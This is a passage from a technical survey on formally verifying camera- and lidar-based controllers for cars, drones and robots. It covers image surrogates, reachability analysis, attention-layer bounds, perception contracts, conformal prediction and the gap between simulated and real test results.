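| Surrogate | Parameters | Typical pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
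| World model, greyscale | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| GAN, colour | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| World model, colour | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models have an advantage in this test because they were trained on the same simulator runs that produced the test images. Cai and colleagues didn't publish the GANs' training data, so the GANs may have been trained on a different scene. Even the best surrogate has a typical error of 30 brightness levels out of 255.

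Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, verify controllers without using the car's state. Their method, SEVIN, trains a variational autoencoder to compress each road image into eight latent variables. It groups the encoded images by steering action, draws a boundary around each group and verifies the controller on all images that the decoder can generate from inside the boundary. A typical property is that the controller steers right for every image in the right-turn group. Most checks took less than a second, compared with 3 to 5 seconds when the verifier worked on the pixels directly.

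However, one of Parameshwaran and Wang's definitions puts images in the right-turn group if the controller already steers right on them. A proof for that group shows that the controller behaves consistently on similar images, but not that turning right is correct. SEVIN also checks only single decisions, and Parameshwaran and Wang leave verifying the closed loop to future work.

### Forward, backward and symbolic analysis

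Akinwande and colleagues combined several methods to settle the cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved. They started with falsification, simulating 5,000 random starts in each cell. They then applied forward, symbolic and backward analysis, in that order, to each remaining cell until one method produced a proof.

Forward analysis bounds the car's distance and speed after each step, for up to 238 steps, without rounding the bounds to grid cells. A cell is safe if the highest possible speed reaches zero before the lowest possible distance does. If the bounds are too loose, the program adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds or divides the cell into smaller ones. It normally uses up to 36 smaller cells, but 144 for three of the greyscale cells.

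Symbolic analysis, like unrolling, bounds several steps as one formula, which soon becomes expensive.

Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes all the states from which the car could still reach it within the remaining time. If none of the states from forward analysis is among them, the car is safe and forward analysis can stop. For example, a car at 10 m/s stops within about 20 m even without braking. If forward analysis shows that after two seconds every car from a cell is slower than 10 m/s and still 25 m from the obstacle, none of them can hit it, and the verifier needs no bounds on the later images.

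The numbers of cells that each method settled were:

| Method | Greyscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification (collision found) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Forward analysis with tighter bounds or smaller cells | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

On the greyscale task, this reduced the unresolved cells from 3,868 to 0. Backward analysis contributed most, even though it received only the cells the other methods couldn't settle. Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why symbolic analysis helped so little.

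The colour task uses a different system. The GAN for colour images was too large for their graphics processor's memory, so they used their own world model instead. They also replaced the original perception network with one that is easier to verify. They proved 4,677 cells safe and left 1,825 unresolved. They haven't yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells, so the unresolved count mainly reflects how far the computation has got.

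The totals are weaker evidence about vision than they seem. About 3,800 of the 6,536 safe cells in the greyscale task would be safe with any network, so the proof depends on the networks' behaviour in about 2,700. In the colour task, there may be as few as 900 such cells so far. Most of the cells with collisions contain starting states from which no controller could have stopped the car. In the greyscale task, harder or earlier braking would have prevented every collision in only about 150 of the 3,464 cells with collisions.

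### The cost of a closed-loop proof

Akinwande and colleagues ran the complete greyscale proof on H100 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). It took 1,043 GPU-hours, each equal to one GPU working for an hour. They settled more than 80% of the cells in the first 160 GPU-hours, averaging a little over a minute per cell. The remaining cells took 880 GPU-hours, or about 26 minutes each.

The colour task has used 550 GPU-hours so far. If this pattern continues, Akinwande and colleagues expect the whole proof to take about 3,600 GPU-hours, or 150 days on one GPU. GPUs can work on separate cells at the same time, so the proof could be finished much sooner on a large cluster.

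They compare the computing time for their greyscale proof with 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method. This comparison is only rough, because the appendix by Cai and colleagues gives that figure for the car with 10 decisions per second, and the hardware also differed. On the cells that the earlier method had already proved safe at 20 decisions per second, the new method took less than 10 GPU-hours.

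Adding a third state variable would require far more computation than enlarging the image. If the obstacle could also move, and the engineers divided its speed into 100 ranges, the grid would have a million cells. At the greyscale task's average time per cell, the proof would take about 12 years on one H100.

Tighter bounds aren't always worth their cost. Geng and colleagues compared four ways of bounding the networks over 20 steps of their braking task:

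| Method | Width of robustness interval | Time per set of starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.96 m | 0.13 s |
| Fast linear bounds | 0.62 m | 1.85 s |
| Full backward linear bounds (CROWN) | 0.23 m | 98 s |
| Star sets | 0.21 m | 149 s |

Star sets describe a region by linear constraints and so preserve more of the connections between variables. Geng and colleagues needed thousands of such computations for their proof, so they chose the fast linear bounds and split the cells further. Splitting isn't enough for every method, however. On CartPole, interval arithmetic proved nothing within the time limit, even after more than 130,000 attempts.

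### Why attention layers are hard to verify

The perception network in the original colour system uses attention, the type of layer on which transformers are based. An attention layer scores every pair of image regions, converts the scores into weights and uses the weights to combine information from across the image. Attention helps the network relate distant parts of the image, but makes the bounds much looser.

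Attention scores are one source of difficulty. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies two uncertain values together. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then x and y are each a valid linear upper bound on their product. For x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the product is 0.09, so y is a tight bound and x is a loose one. For other inputs, x is the tighter bound.

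Taking the smaller of the two bounds would be best, but the result is no longer linear. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) express this choice with a ReLU, because the smaller of x and y equals x − ReLU(x − y). A verifier can then bound it with its existing methods for ReLUs. They tested this on networks that classify the sentiment of text, not on images, and say transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

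The conversion of scores into weights causes further slack. The usual function is the softmax, which gives the score s(j) the weight

w(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(r))

where the sum runs over all the scores. Suppose there are two scores, each between 0 and 1. The true weight of either one lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Bounding the numerator and the denominator separately gives a range from 0.18 to 1.36, which includes impossible weights above 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) avoids this by computing exact bounds on weighted sums of the softmax outputs when each score has its own range. But if the two scores always rise and fall together, both weights are always 0.5, and no method that starts from separate ranges can find this out.

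Akinwande and colleagues measured the effect on the braking task. They gave each of three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours, starting with the same 100 cells:

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

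The verifier proved fewer than half as many cells for an attention network as for a convolutional network of nearly the same size and accuracy. The large attention network was more than twice as accurate as the convolutional one, but the verifier proved only a twelfth as many cells for it. An engineer may therefore have to accept worse distance estimates to get a proof within a reasonable time.

Verification is possible with attention, but much slower. For a transformer version making 10 decisions per second, Cai and colleagues proved 5,707 cells safe and left only 776 unresolved. The three-step computation took about 3,609 hours, nearly ten times as long as for the convolutional version.

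### No guarantee that the surrogate matches the camera

Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces. They measured its error on held-out images, all from the simulator. A proof about a physical car would need either evidence that the surrogate matches the simulator and the simulator matches the real camera, or a surrogate trained and tested on real images. Akinwande and colleagues plan to train world models on real camera data. Geng and colleagues also limit their proofs to the surrogate, and suggest that future work could statistically bound how far the real system's path differs from the modelled one.

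The gap matters most for the cells marked safe, because a camera image that the surrogate never produces could still cause a crash from one of them. Collisions are easier to check because engineers can recreate each one in CARLA from its starting state and, in the colour task, the sun's height at every step.

The proofs also have a smaller gap, because the program computes its bounds with rounded numbers and Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that the proofs account for every rounding error. They compare results at two levels of precision, which can reveal problems but doesn't guarantee that there are none.

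## Proving safety from a bound on perception error

To verify the braking system, Akinwande and colleagues needed a model of the camera and a perception network small enough for them to bound its outputs. Engineers can avoid both requirements by treating the camera and the network together as a black box. They specify how large the estimation error may be in each state, then prove that the robot is safe as long as the errors stay within that limit. The proof involves only the control law and the dynamics, so a larger network doesn't make it harder. However, it doesn't show that the network's errors stay within the limit, which engineers can check only by testing.

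### Perception contracts

Let h(s, e) be the estimate that the camera and network produce in state s under conditions e, such as the lighting. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a function M that gives a set M(s) of acceptable estimates for each state s. It has to meet two conditions over a chosen set of states S and a chosen set of conditions E:

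- Conformance: h(s, e) lies in M(s) for every s in S and every e in E.
- Correctness: the closed loop meets its safety requirement even if each estimate can be any member of M(s).

If S contains every state the robot can reach, conformance and correctness together prove that the robot is safe. Engineers don't know the reachable states before the proof, but Li and colleagues point out that a very rough over-approximation is enough for S.

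Take a cart that must stay within 1 metre of a painted line. Its state s is its distance to the right of the line in metres, and ŝ is the network's estimate of s. At each step, the controller moves the cart back by a fifth of the estimated distance, while the uneven floor can push it up to 0.1 m either way:

s(t+1) = s(t) − 0.2ŝ(t) + w(t),  |w(t)| ≤ 0.1

If the estimate is off by at most b(s), the next distance from the line is at most 0.8|s| + 0.2b(s) + 0.1. The cart therefore stays within 1 m if

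b(s) ≤ 4.5 − 4|s|

When the cart is on the line, a perception error of up to 4.5 m is harmless. The limit falls to 2.5 m when the cart is half a metre away and to 0.5 m at the edge. At 0.9 m from the line, the limit is also 0.9 m. If the network wrongly places the cart on the line when it is 0.9 m away, the cart does not steer, and the floor can then push it to the edge, exactly 1 m from the line.

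The contract M(s) is the interval from s − b(s) to s + b(s). A cart that starts within 1 m of the line is still within 1 m after one step, so the same argument applies to every later step. A single limit for all states would have to be 0.5 m. That limit would rule out a network that is off by 0.8 m near the line and 0.3 m near the edge, even though the cart would be safe with it. Unfortunately, perception is often least accurate near the edge, as it was for the taxiing network TaxiNet.

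Mitra and colleagues note that network verifiers can't check conformance, because a contract relates the estimate to the true state, which isn't part of the network's input. This is an obstacle when nobody has a model of the observation process. On Yang and Rinard's simplified road, the ray tracer is such a model, and Tiler's error bounds for each cell amount to a contract with a proof of conformance. In most other scenes, engineers have to rely on tests.

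### Lane tracking and crop rows

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a small electric car that follows a lane in a simulator. Its perception network, LaneNet, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, 128 times as many as in the simplified road scene, and finds the pixels in lane markings. Further software fits curves to these pixels and computes the car's distance from the lane's centre and its heading relative to the lane. The lane is 4 m wide, and the controller steers ten times per second.

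The researchers divided the states with offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell, they built M(s) in two steps:

1. They used linear regression on labelled images to find the network's typical estimate for each true offset and heading. This estimate is the centre of M(s), so the contract allows for a consistent bias.
2. They used a solver to find the closest estimate to this centre that would make the controller steer unsafely from some state in the cell. They set the radius of M(s) just below that distance.

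The size of M(s) therefore comes from the safety requirement rather than from the network's errors. Steering counted as unsafe if it increased the tracking error, which combines the car's offset and heading. Computing the sets for a whole grid took 5 to 23 minutes. The program checker CBMC then confirmed that the controller's actual C code never increases the tracking error as long as every estimate lies within M(s).

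CBMC's result says nothing about how often LaneNet's estimates lie within M(s). Hsieh and colleagues measured this share, which they call precision, on at least 300 test images per cell. If a share p̂ of n independent test images conforms, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit on the true share p:

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

This limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 300 images and δ = 0.1, the square root is 0.062, so if 95% of the images in a cell conform, one can be 90% confident that the true share is at least 88.8%.

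With the finest grid, precision exceeded 90% in several cells but was close to zero around the centre of the lane. A perfectly centred and aligned car has no tracking error, so almost any wrong estimate increases that error, and M(s) shrinks to almost nothing. The researchers then required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, similar to the cart's limit of 1 m. This removed the problem at the centre, but precision remained low where the car was far from the centre and pointing outwards.

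The images came from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. When Hsieh and colleagues tested only on the two-lane road, precision rose in the same cells, because the estimates varied less. This is evidence that a fixed site helps. In their abstract, they also promise to evaluate lighting, road surface and plant type, but they pooled the day and dawn images, so the results don't show how much lighting matters.

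The same method worked on a simulated agricultural robot that drives between rows of crops 76 cm apart. Its network, a ResNet-18, estimates the robot's offset and heading. The test images showed maize at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Precision again rose with finer grids and was low near the centre and in the most dangerous corners of the grid. Here too, Hsieh and colleagues pooled the five kinds of field, so the results don't show how performance varies by crop or growth stage.

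With a precision of 90% and ten decisions per second, an average of one estimate per second would fall outside M(s), and the proof doesn't cover what happens next. The precision is therefore not the probability that the car is safe. Many of the estimates outside M(s) may be harmless, because the closest unsafe estimate limits the radius of M(s) in every direction. But errors can also persist over several images and push the car the same way each time.

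### Landing an aircraft and flying through gates

Li and colleagues set the size of M(s) from test data and then check whether the robot is safe. Their algorithm samples states and conditions, fits the centre of M(s) by regression, and chooses a radius large enough for M(s) to contain a given share of the estimates. It then computes the reachable sets. If these leave the permitted region, the algorithm discards the conditions with the largest perception errors, splits the set of starting states, and tries again. It returns either a contract and the conditions it covers, or a set of starting states and conditions that violate the requirement.

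The first case study is an aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 km away at 10 metres per second. Its state has six variables, three for position and one each for heading, pitch and speed. A network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that get smaller towards the touchdown point. The environmental conditions were the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

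The researchers wanted at least 90% of estimates to conform, with a margin of 1% and δ = 0.001. Solving Hoeffding's inequality for n gives about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. Strictly, the inequality requires samples that weren't used to fit M, but they fitted M and measured conformance on the same data.

After 12 rounds, the algorithm had discarded many of the conditions with dim or very bright ambient light. It also discarded some with nearly normal ambient light and the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. The same sun angles didn't cause this problem in dimmer ambient light, since the sun made up for the missing light. Engineers who varied only one condition at a time could miss this interaction.

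In the second study, a drone flies through a sequence of gates. Its state has 12 variables, for position, orientation and the rates at which both change. The perception software is a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the drone's position and favours those that match the camera image. The researchers varied fog and ambient light in images generated by a neural radiance field of their laboratory. Because perception was very sensitive to these conditions, they aimed for a conformance of only 70%. The algorithm needed 23 rounds and kept only conditions close to clear air and full light.

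| | Aircraft landing | Drone through gates |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Estimates within the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Simulated runs that met the requirement in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Estimates within the contract during these runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Simulated runs that violated the requirement in discarded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The contracts clearly separated good conditions from bad ones. But even at 98.6% conformance, about 14 of the roughly 1,000 estimates in each landing fell outside the contract on average, and one landing left the computed reachable sets. The proof applies only if every estimate conforms, so it doesn't cover landings with nonconforming estimates. The main evidence for safety is that all 30 simulated landings succeeded. On its own, that shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

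### From single images to whole runs

The safety proof requires the error bound to hold at every step of a run. If each of T estimates violates the bound with a probability of at most p, the probability of at least one violation is at most Tp. For a run of 1,000 images, keeping Tp to 5% or less requires p to be at most 0.005%. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 60,000 independent test images with no violations. Images from the same run aren't independent, so it is better to count whole runs.

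Conformal prediction does this without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. The engineers record N test runs, called calibration runs, and note the largest perception error in each one. They sort these values from smallest to largest, z(1) to z(N), and choose

q = z(k),  k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The largest error in a new run is then at most q with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the new run is just like the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1 runs, so the chance that it ranks among the k smallest is at least k/(N + 1).

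With α = 0.05 and N = 19, k is 19, so q is the largest error in the runs. If q is 0.4 m for the cart, it is below the cart's lowest limit, which is 0.5 m at the edge. The cart therefore stays within 1 m of the line throughout a new run with probability at least 95%. With fewer than 19 runs, k would exceed N and conformal prediction would give no finite bound. A guarantee of 99% needs at least 99 runs, and 99.9% needs at least 999.

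The 95% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineers could have recorded. If their 19 runs happened to be easy, q is too small. There is about a 14% chance that the bound from 19 independent runs holds in fewer than 90% of future runs. More runs reduce this chance. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the obstacles that a robot must avoid. Because of this problem, it points to a version of conformal prediction with a guarantee for the particular data set.

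### Different bounds in different regions

A single bound for a whole run has to allow for the worst error anywhere, even if the network is accurate in most states. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into K regions and computes a separate bound for each. Each bound is based on the largest error that occurs while the robot is in that region, and may fail with probability at most α/K instead of α. The probability that any of the K bounds fails during a run is then at most K × α/K = α.

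A verifier computes the reachable sets by assuming any error within these bounds is possible. The robot can leave these sets only if some earlier error exceeded its bound, so it stays inside them for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

With more regions, the bounds can fit the errors more closely, but each bound has to hold with a higher probability. With 1,500 calibration runs and α = 0.05, a single bound is the 75th largest error. With seven regions, each bound has to hold in 99.3% of runs, so it is the 10th largest error in its region. Waite and colleagues place the borders between regions with a search algorithm that gives more weight to errors early in a run, because these have more time to widen the reachable sets.

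They tested the method on MountainCar, using 4,000 simulated runs. The perception network estimates the car's position from 400-by-600-pixel greyscale images, and the controller also receives the true speed. With one error bound for all positions, the computed range of positions grew as wide as 0.94 units, about half the 1.8-unit track. With a separate bound for each of seven regions, the range was never wider than 0.115 units. An earlier method, in which the bound depends on time since the start rather than on position, produced a range up to 0.225 units wide.

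Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, repeated the comparison with a stronger version of the time-based method. The total width in the table is the sum over all 90 steps, and the last column gives the share of 2,000 new test runs in which no error exceeded its bound:

| Bounds | Total width | Largest width | Computing time | Runs within the bounds |
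|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 116 h | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.07 | 0.203 | 100 h | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 107 h | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 h | 95.2% |
| Depending on time | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 h | 94.2% |

The shares are close to the intended 95%, so the bounds are about as wide as they need to be. The computation took longer with seven regions because a reachable set often overlaps several of them, and the verifier has to follow each case separately. Geng and colleagues also let the failure probability differ between regions, but this changed the total width by less than 4%.

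*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot that follows another robot by camera. Perception errors grow as the leader approaches the edge of the image, so the method computes separate bounds for different categories of relative position. The follower can then move freely while the leader is near the middle of the image, but must move more cautiously when it is about to lose sight of the leader.

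### From the estimate back to the true value

A perception contract gives the acceptable estimates for a known state, but a robot in operation has only the estimate and needs to know which true values are plausible. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore trains a small network to compute an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. The training loss penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value or are larger than necessary.

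A physical quadcopter used this method to land on a pad with a printed marker. It had to switch off its motors inside a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box at the pad. If the ellipsoid fit in this box, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise, it flew to a new position and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 attempts, compared with 1 in 10 when it trusted every estimate.

A motion capture system supplied the quadcopter's true state for the 5,000 training measurements. Sun and colleagues report that the true position fell outside the ellipsoid in only 0.19% of new measurements. The exact figure is doubtful, because they describe a test with about 300 measurements, where a single miss would be 0.33%.

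### When deployment differs from the tests

Sun and colleagues also increased the delay of the camera images by enlarging a software buffer. With the buffer five times as large as in training, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 11.05% of measurements, even though the room, marker and quadcopter were the same as before.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness. It assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. On MountainCar, the researchers trained the perception network on images with varying contrast, then blurred the images in all 4,000 runs. The bounds were valid because the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs. If the blur became worse after calibration, the 95% guarantee would no longer apply.

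Changing the controller can also violate the assumption, even with the same camera and network, because the robot then visits different states. Waite and colleagues collected all their runs with the controller they wanted to verify. They leave both a change of controller and the move from a simulator to a physical robot for future work. Li and colleagues likewise limit their contracts to cases where operating conditions follow the same distribution as test conditions.

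### Compared with proofs over images

Contracts work even with networks as large as LaneNet. Engineers can also record the calibration runs with the real camera, so the data include noise, reflections and dust on the lens without anyone having to model them. So far, though, most of the contract studies have used simulators, with the quadcopter study as the exception.

A conformal guarantee is weaker than a proof over images. The proof shows that the robot is safe from every starting state in a cell, provided that the camera model is right. The conformal guarantee is an average over the starting states in the tests, so it can hold even if the robot always fails when it starts from one rarely used corner.

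If a warehouse cart makes 200 runs a day, a 95% guarantee allows the errors to exceed their bounds in ten of them. Not every such run ends in a collision, but the proof no longer rules one out. To reduce the number of such runs to one a year, the engineers would need at least 72,999 calibration runs, about as many as the cart makes in a year.

A fixed site makes it easier to argue that future runs will resemble the calibration runs. Engineers can record the calibration runs in the same aisle, with the same lamps, camera and controller, and can monitor some of these conditions during operation. The resemblance is still an assumption, however. A hundred runs recorded on one sunny morning sample the weather only once, and they don't show how the network performs in December, when low sun shines through the loading door. Runs spread over a whole year would cover the seasons, but not later changes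 such as a replaced lamp.

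## Testing a verified racing car in real corridors

Calibration runs show how well a robot's perception works under the recorded conditions. Verifying a controller in a model of a building and then letting it drive in that building tests a proof more directly. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) did this in *Case Study* with a one-tenth-scale racing car that has to take a right-angled turn between two corridors.

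The car has no camera and steers by lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of many laser beams. Like a proof for a vision controller, the car's proof includes an observation process, a network and the dynamics, and it assumes that the modelled readings include the real ones. Lidar is probably easier to model than a camera, because lamps and wall colours affect a distance reading much less than they affect an image.

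### From a laser beam to a distance

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, had already shown how to verify a lidar-steered robot among polygonal obstacles at known positions. Their lidar always faces the same way, as it would on a quadcopter that never turns. Each beam meets a given wall at a fixed angle, so while it hits that wall, the distance it measures is a linear function of the robot's position. They divided the floor into regions where each beam keeps hitting the same wall, so that within a region the lidar acts like one more linear layer in front of the network. They tested the method only in numerical simulations.

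The racing car does turn, which makes its lidar harder to model. Suppose a wall is at a perpendicular distance d from the car, and a beam leaves the car at an angle φ to that perpendicular. The lidar measures

y = d / cos φ

A small uncertainty about the car's heading causes a large uncertainty about the length of any beam that runs nearly parallel to a wall. If the wall is 75 cm away, a beam at 30 degrees from the perpendicular travels 87 cm, and turning the car by 1 degree changes this by less than 1 cm. A beam at 80 degrees travels 4.3 m, and the same turn changes its length to 3.9 or 4.8 m, depending on the direction.

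Near the corner, the verifier may be unable to determine which wall a beam hits, so it must follow each possibility separately. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of beams. The car's lidar has a range of 5 m and 1,081 beams, but Ivanov and colleagues trained controllers that use only 21, 41 or 61 of them.

### What the proofs cover

The car's state is its two-dimensional position, speed and heading. The motor runs at constant throttle, which takes the car to about 2.4 metres per second, and the network sets the steering angle ten times per second. At top speed, the car moves about 24 cm between steering decisions. With its wheels fully turned, it takes about 1.1 seconds to round a right-angled corner, so the network steers through the turn using roughly 11 lidar scans.

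The property is that the car stays at least 30 cm from the walls for 7 seconds, from any starting point in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the corridor. Seven seconds is long enough for the car to accelerate, turn and get about halfway along the next corridor. The modelled track is a square with four such turns, but the proof covers only one. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using the repeated structure to avoid verifying long drives, but leave this to future work.

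The networks were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every step without a crash and a penalty for large steering angles on the straights, to encourage smooth steering, which is easier to verify. They have two layers of 64 or 128 neurons and use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. The slope of tanh is 1 − h² where its value is h, so the verifier, Verisig, can rewrite each layer as a differential equation, like those that describe the car's motion. An existing program for such equations then bounds the combined behaviour of the network and the car.

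Verisig checked the starting strip in slices 0.5 cm wide. If the proof failed, the researchers tried slices of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm. Verisig verified 10 of the 12 controllers with 21 lidar beams, seven with the widest slices and three with slices of 0.2 cm. Each slice took an average of 1.1 to 6.4 hours, depending on the controller, and the whole strip took roughly 50 to 470 processor-hours. Less than a fifth of that time went to analyzing the network, and the rest went to the car's motion and the lidar.

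Verification soon became too difficult as the number of beams increased. With 41 beams, Verisig could handle only the smaller network, and the researchers stopped the runs for 2 of the 100 slices after 24 hours. With 61 beams, it finished neither network, and the researchers gave up after ten hours on slices 0.1 cm wide.

### 240 runs in a real building

The real corridors had the same dimensions as the modelled ones, but some of their surfaces reflected the laser like a mirror. When a beam bounces away, the lidar registers no obstacle in that direction, so a wall 1 m away can look like open space. With the car standing still, more than 90% of the other beams were within 5 cm of the model's prediction.

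Ivanov and colleagues tested the 12 controllers with 21 beams. Each drove ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified corridor. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall:

| Controllers | Number | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified with 0.5 cm slices | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Verified with 0.2 cm slices | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
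| Not verified | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, the car crashed in 11 of 120 runs, and ten of those crashes involved verified controllers. In the model, a verified car never comes within 30 cm of a wall, so these ten crashes don't contradict the proofs but show that at least one assumption was false during each run. Ivanov and colleagues blame lidar faults that the covers did not eliminate.

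The paper also describes verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered corridor. The counts support only the weaker claim that verified controllers were usually safe there. The two unverified controllers were usually safe too, so verification didn't distinguish safe controllers from unsafe ones. With only two unverified controllers, the experiment could hardly have shown a difference.

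In the unmodified corridor, the car crashed in 48 of 120 runs. The seven controllers that Verisig could verify with wide slices did much better than the others. The training algorithm explains this difference at least as well as ease of verification does, even if needing narrow slices is a sign that a controller overreacts to small changes in its readings. The researchers trained six of the seven with TD3, a newer and more stable version of DDPG, the learning algorithm they used for all the other controllers. The seventh, trained with DDPG, was safe in only 2 of 10 runs.

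The researchers could reproduce the crashes in simulation once the physical car's recorded scans had shown them the pattern of missing beams. They simulated four of the controllers with five beams removed at random around the turn, and the controllers were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. The same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of 10 real runs in the unmodified corridor, which is nearly the same order. Training a controller to withstand the missing beams didn't work with either algorithm.

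### Do simulated failures recur on a track?

One building and one small car can't show how often verdicts from simulation generally hold in the real world. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar comparison with a full-size car. The 93.3% that Habeeb and colleagues cite in defence of their mesh models comes from this experiment. The experiment consisted of simulated tests followed by real ones, without any proof about the controller.

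The car, which ran the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers built a detailed 3D model of the test track and varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers then chose seven cases and repeated each of them two to five times on the track, using a dummy:

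| Verdict in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5% of unsafe simulated cases were also unsafe on the track, or five runs out of eight. Those eight runs repeat only two cases, and even if they were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%. Of the safe simulated cases, 93.3% were also safe on the track, or 14 runs out of 15. In the exception, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

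A guarantee from simulation would apply to the real car if every real run stayed closer to its simulated counterpart than the safety margin. In one of the clearly safe cases, the simulated car kept 2.95 m more than the required distance. When the researchers simulated one of that case's track runs again using the measured timings, the largest deviation averaged 5.85, on a scale that counts a metre and a second equally. That is about twice the margin, so the simulated result doesn't guarantee that the real car is safe. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator isn't yet accurate enough to provide guarantees.

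More realistic images would have closed only part of this gap. A person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, and the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modeled a slight slope imprecisely. Apollo also behaved differently when the researchers reran the same simulation. Perception did matter in the only collision, where Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

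Later work with small cars supports this. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares a physical car with a faithful digital copy and still reports critical shortcomings in tests that use only the copy. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tests a small car indoors and adds stages between pure simulation and real driving. Comparing the stages helps show whether the car's movement, sensors or overall behaviour kept a failure from transferring.

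### The right order but the wrong failure rate

Most recent comparisons of simulated and real performance involve robot arms and test whether a simulator ranks controllers in the right order. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a careful comparison in which an operator moves the real objects until they match an overlay of the simulated scene, so both tests start from the same state. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was at least 0.897.

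Even with a correlation that high, simulated success rates can differ greatly from real ones. In one task from *SimFoundry* (2026), three controllers stacked dishes in 100%, 100% and 40% of real attempts but in only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones, which still gives a correlation of 0.88.

Other simulators overestimate how often a controller will succeed. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every controller's success rate was higher in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the 67 paired attempts with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation. One controller put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily pushed it out of place.

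Learned simulators can overestimate or underestimate a robot's performance. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in the simulator than in reality, while *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a video-generating world model that underestimates success.

An engineer choosing between two controllers only needs to know how they rank, but a safety case requires the actual failure rate. These studies don't suggest a standard correction that would work for every simulator.

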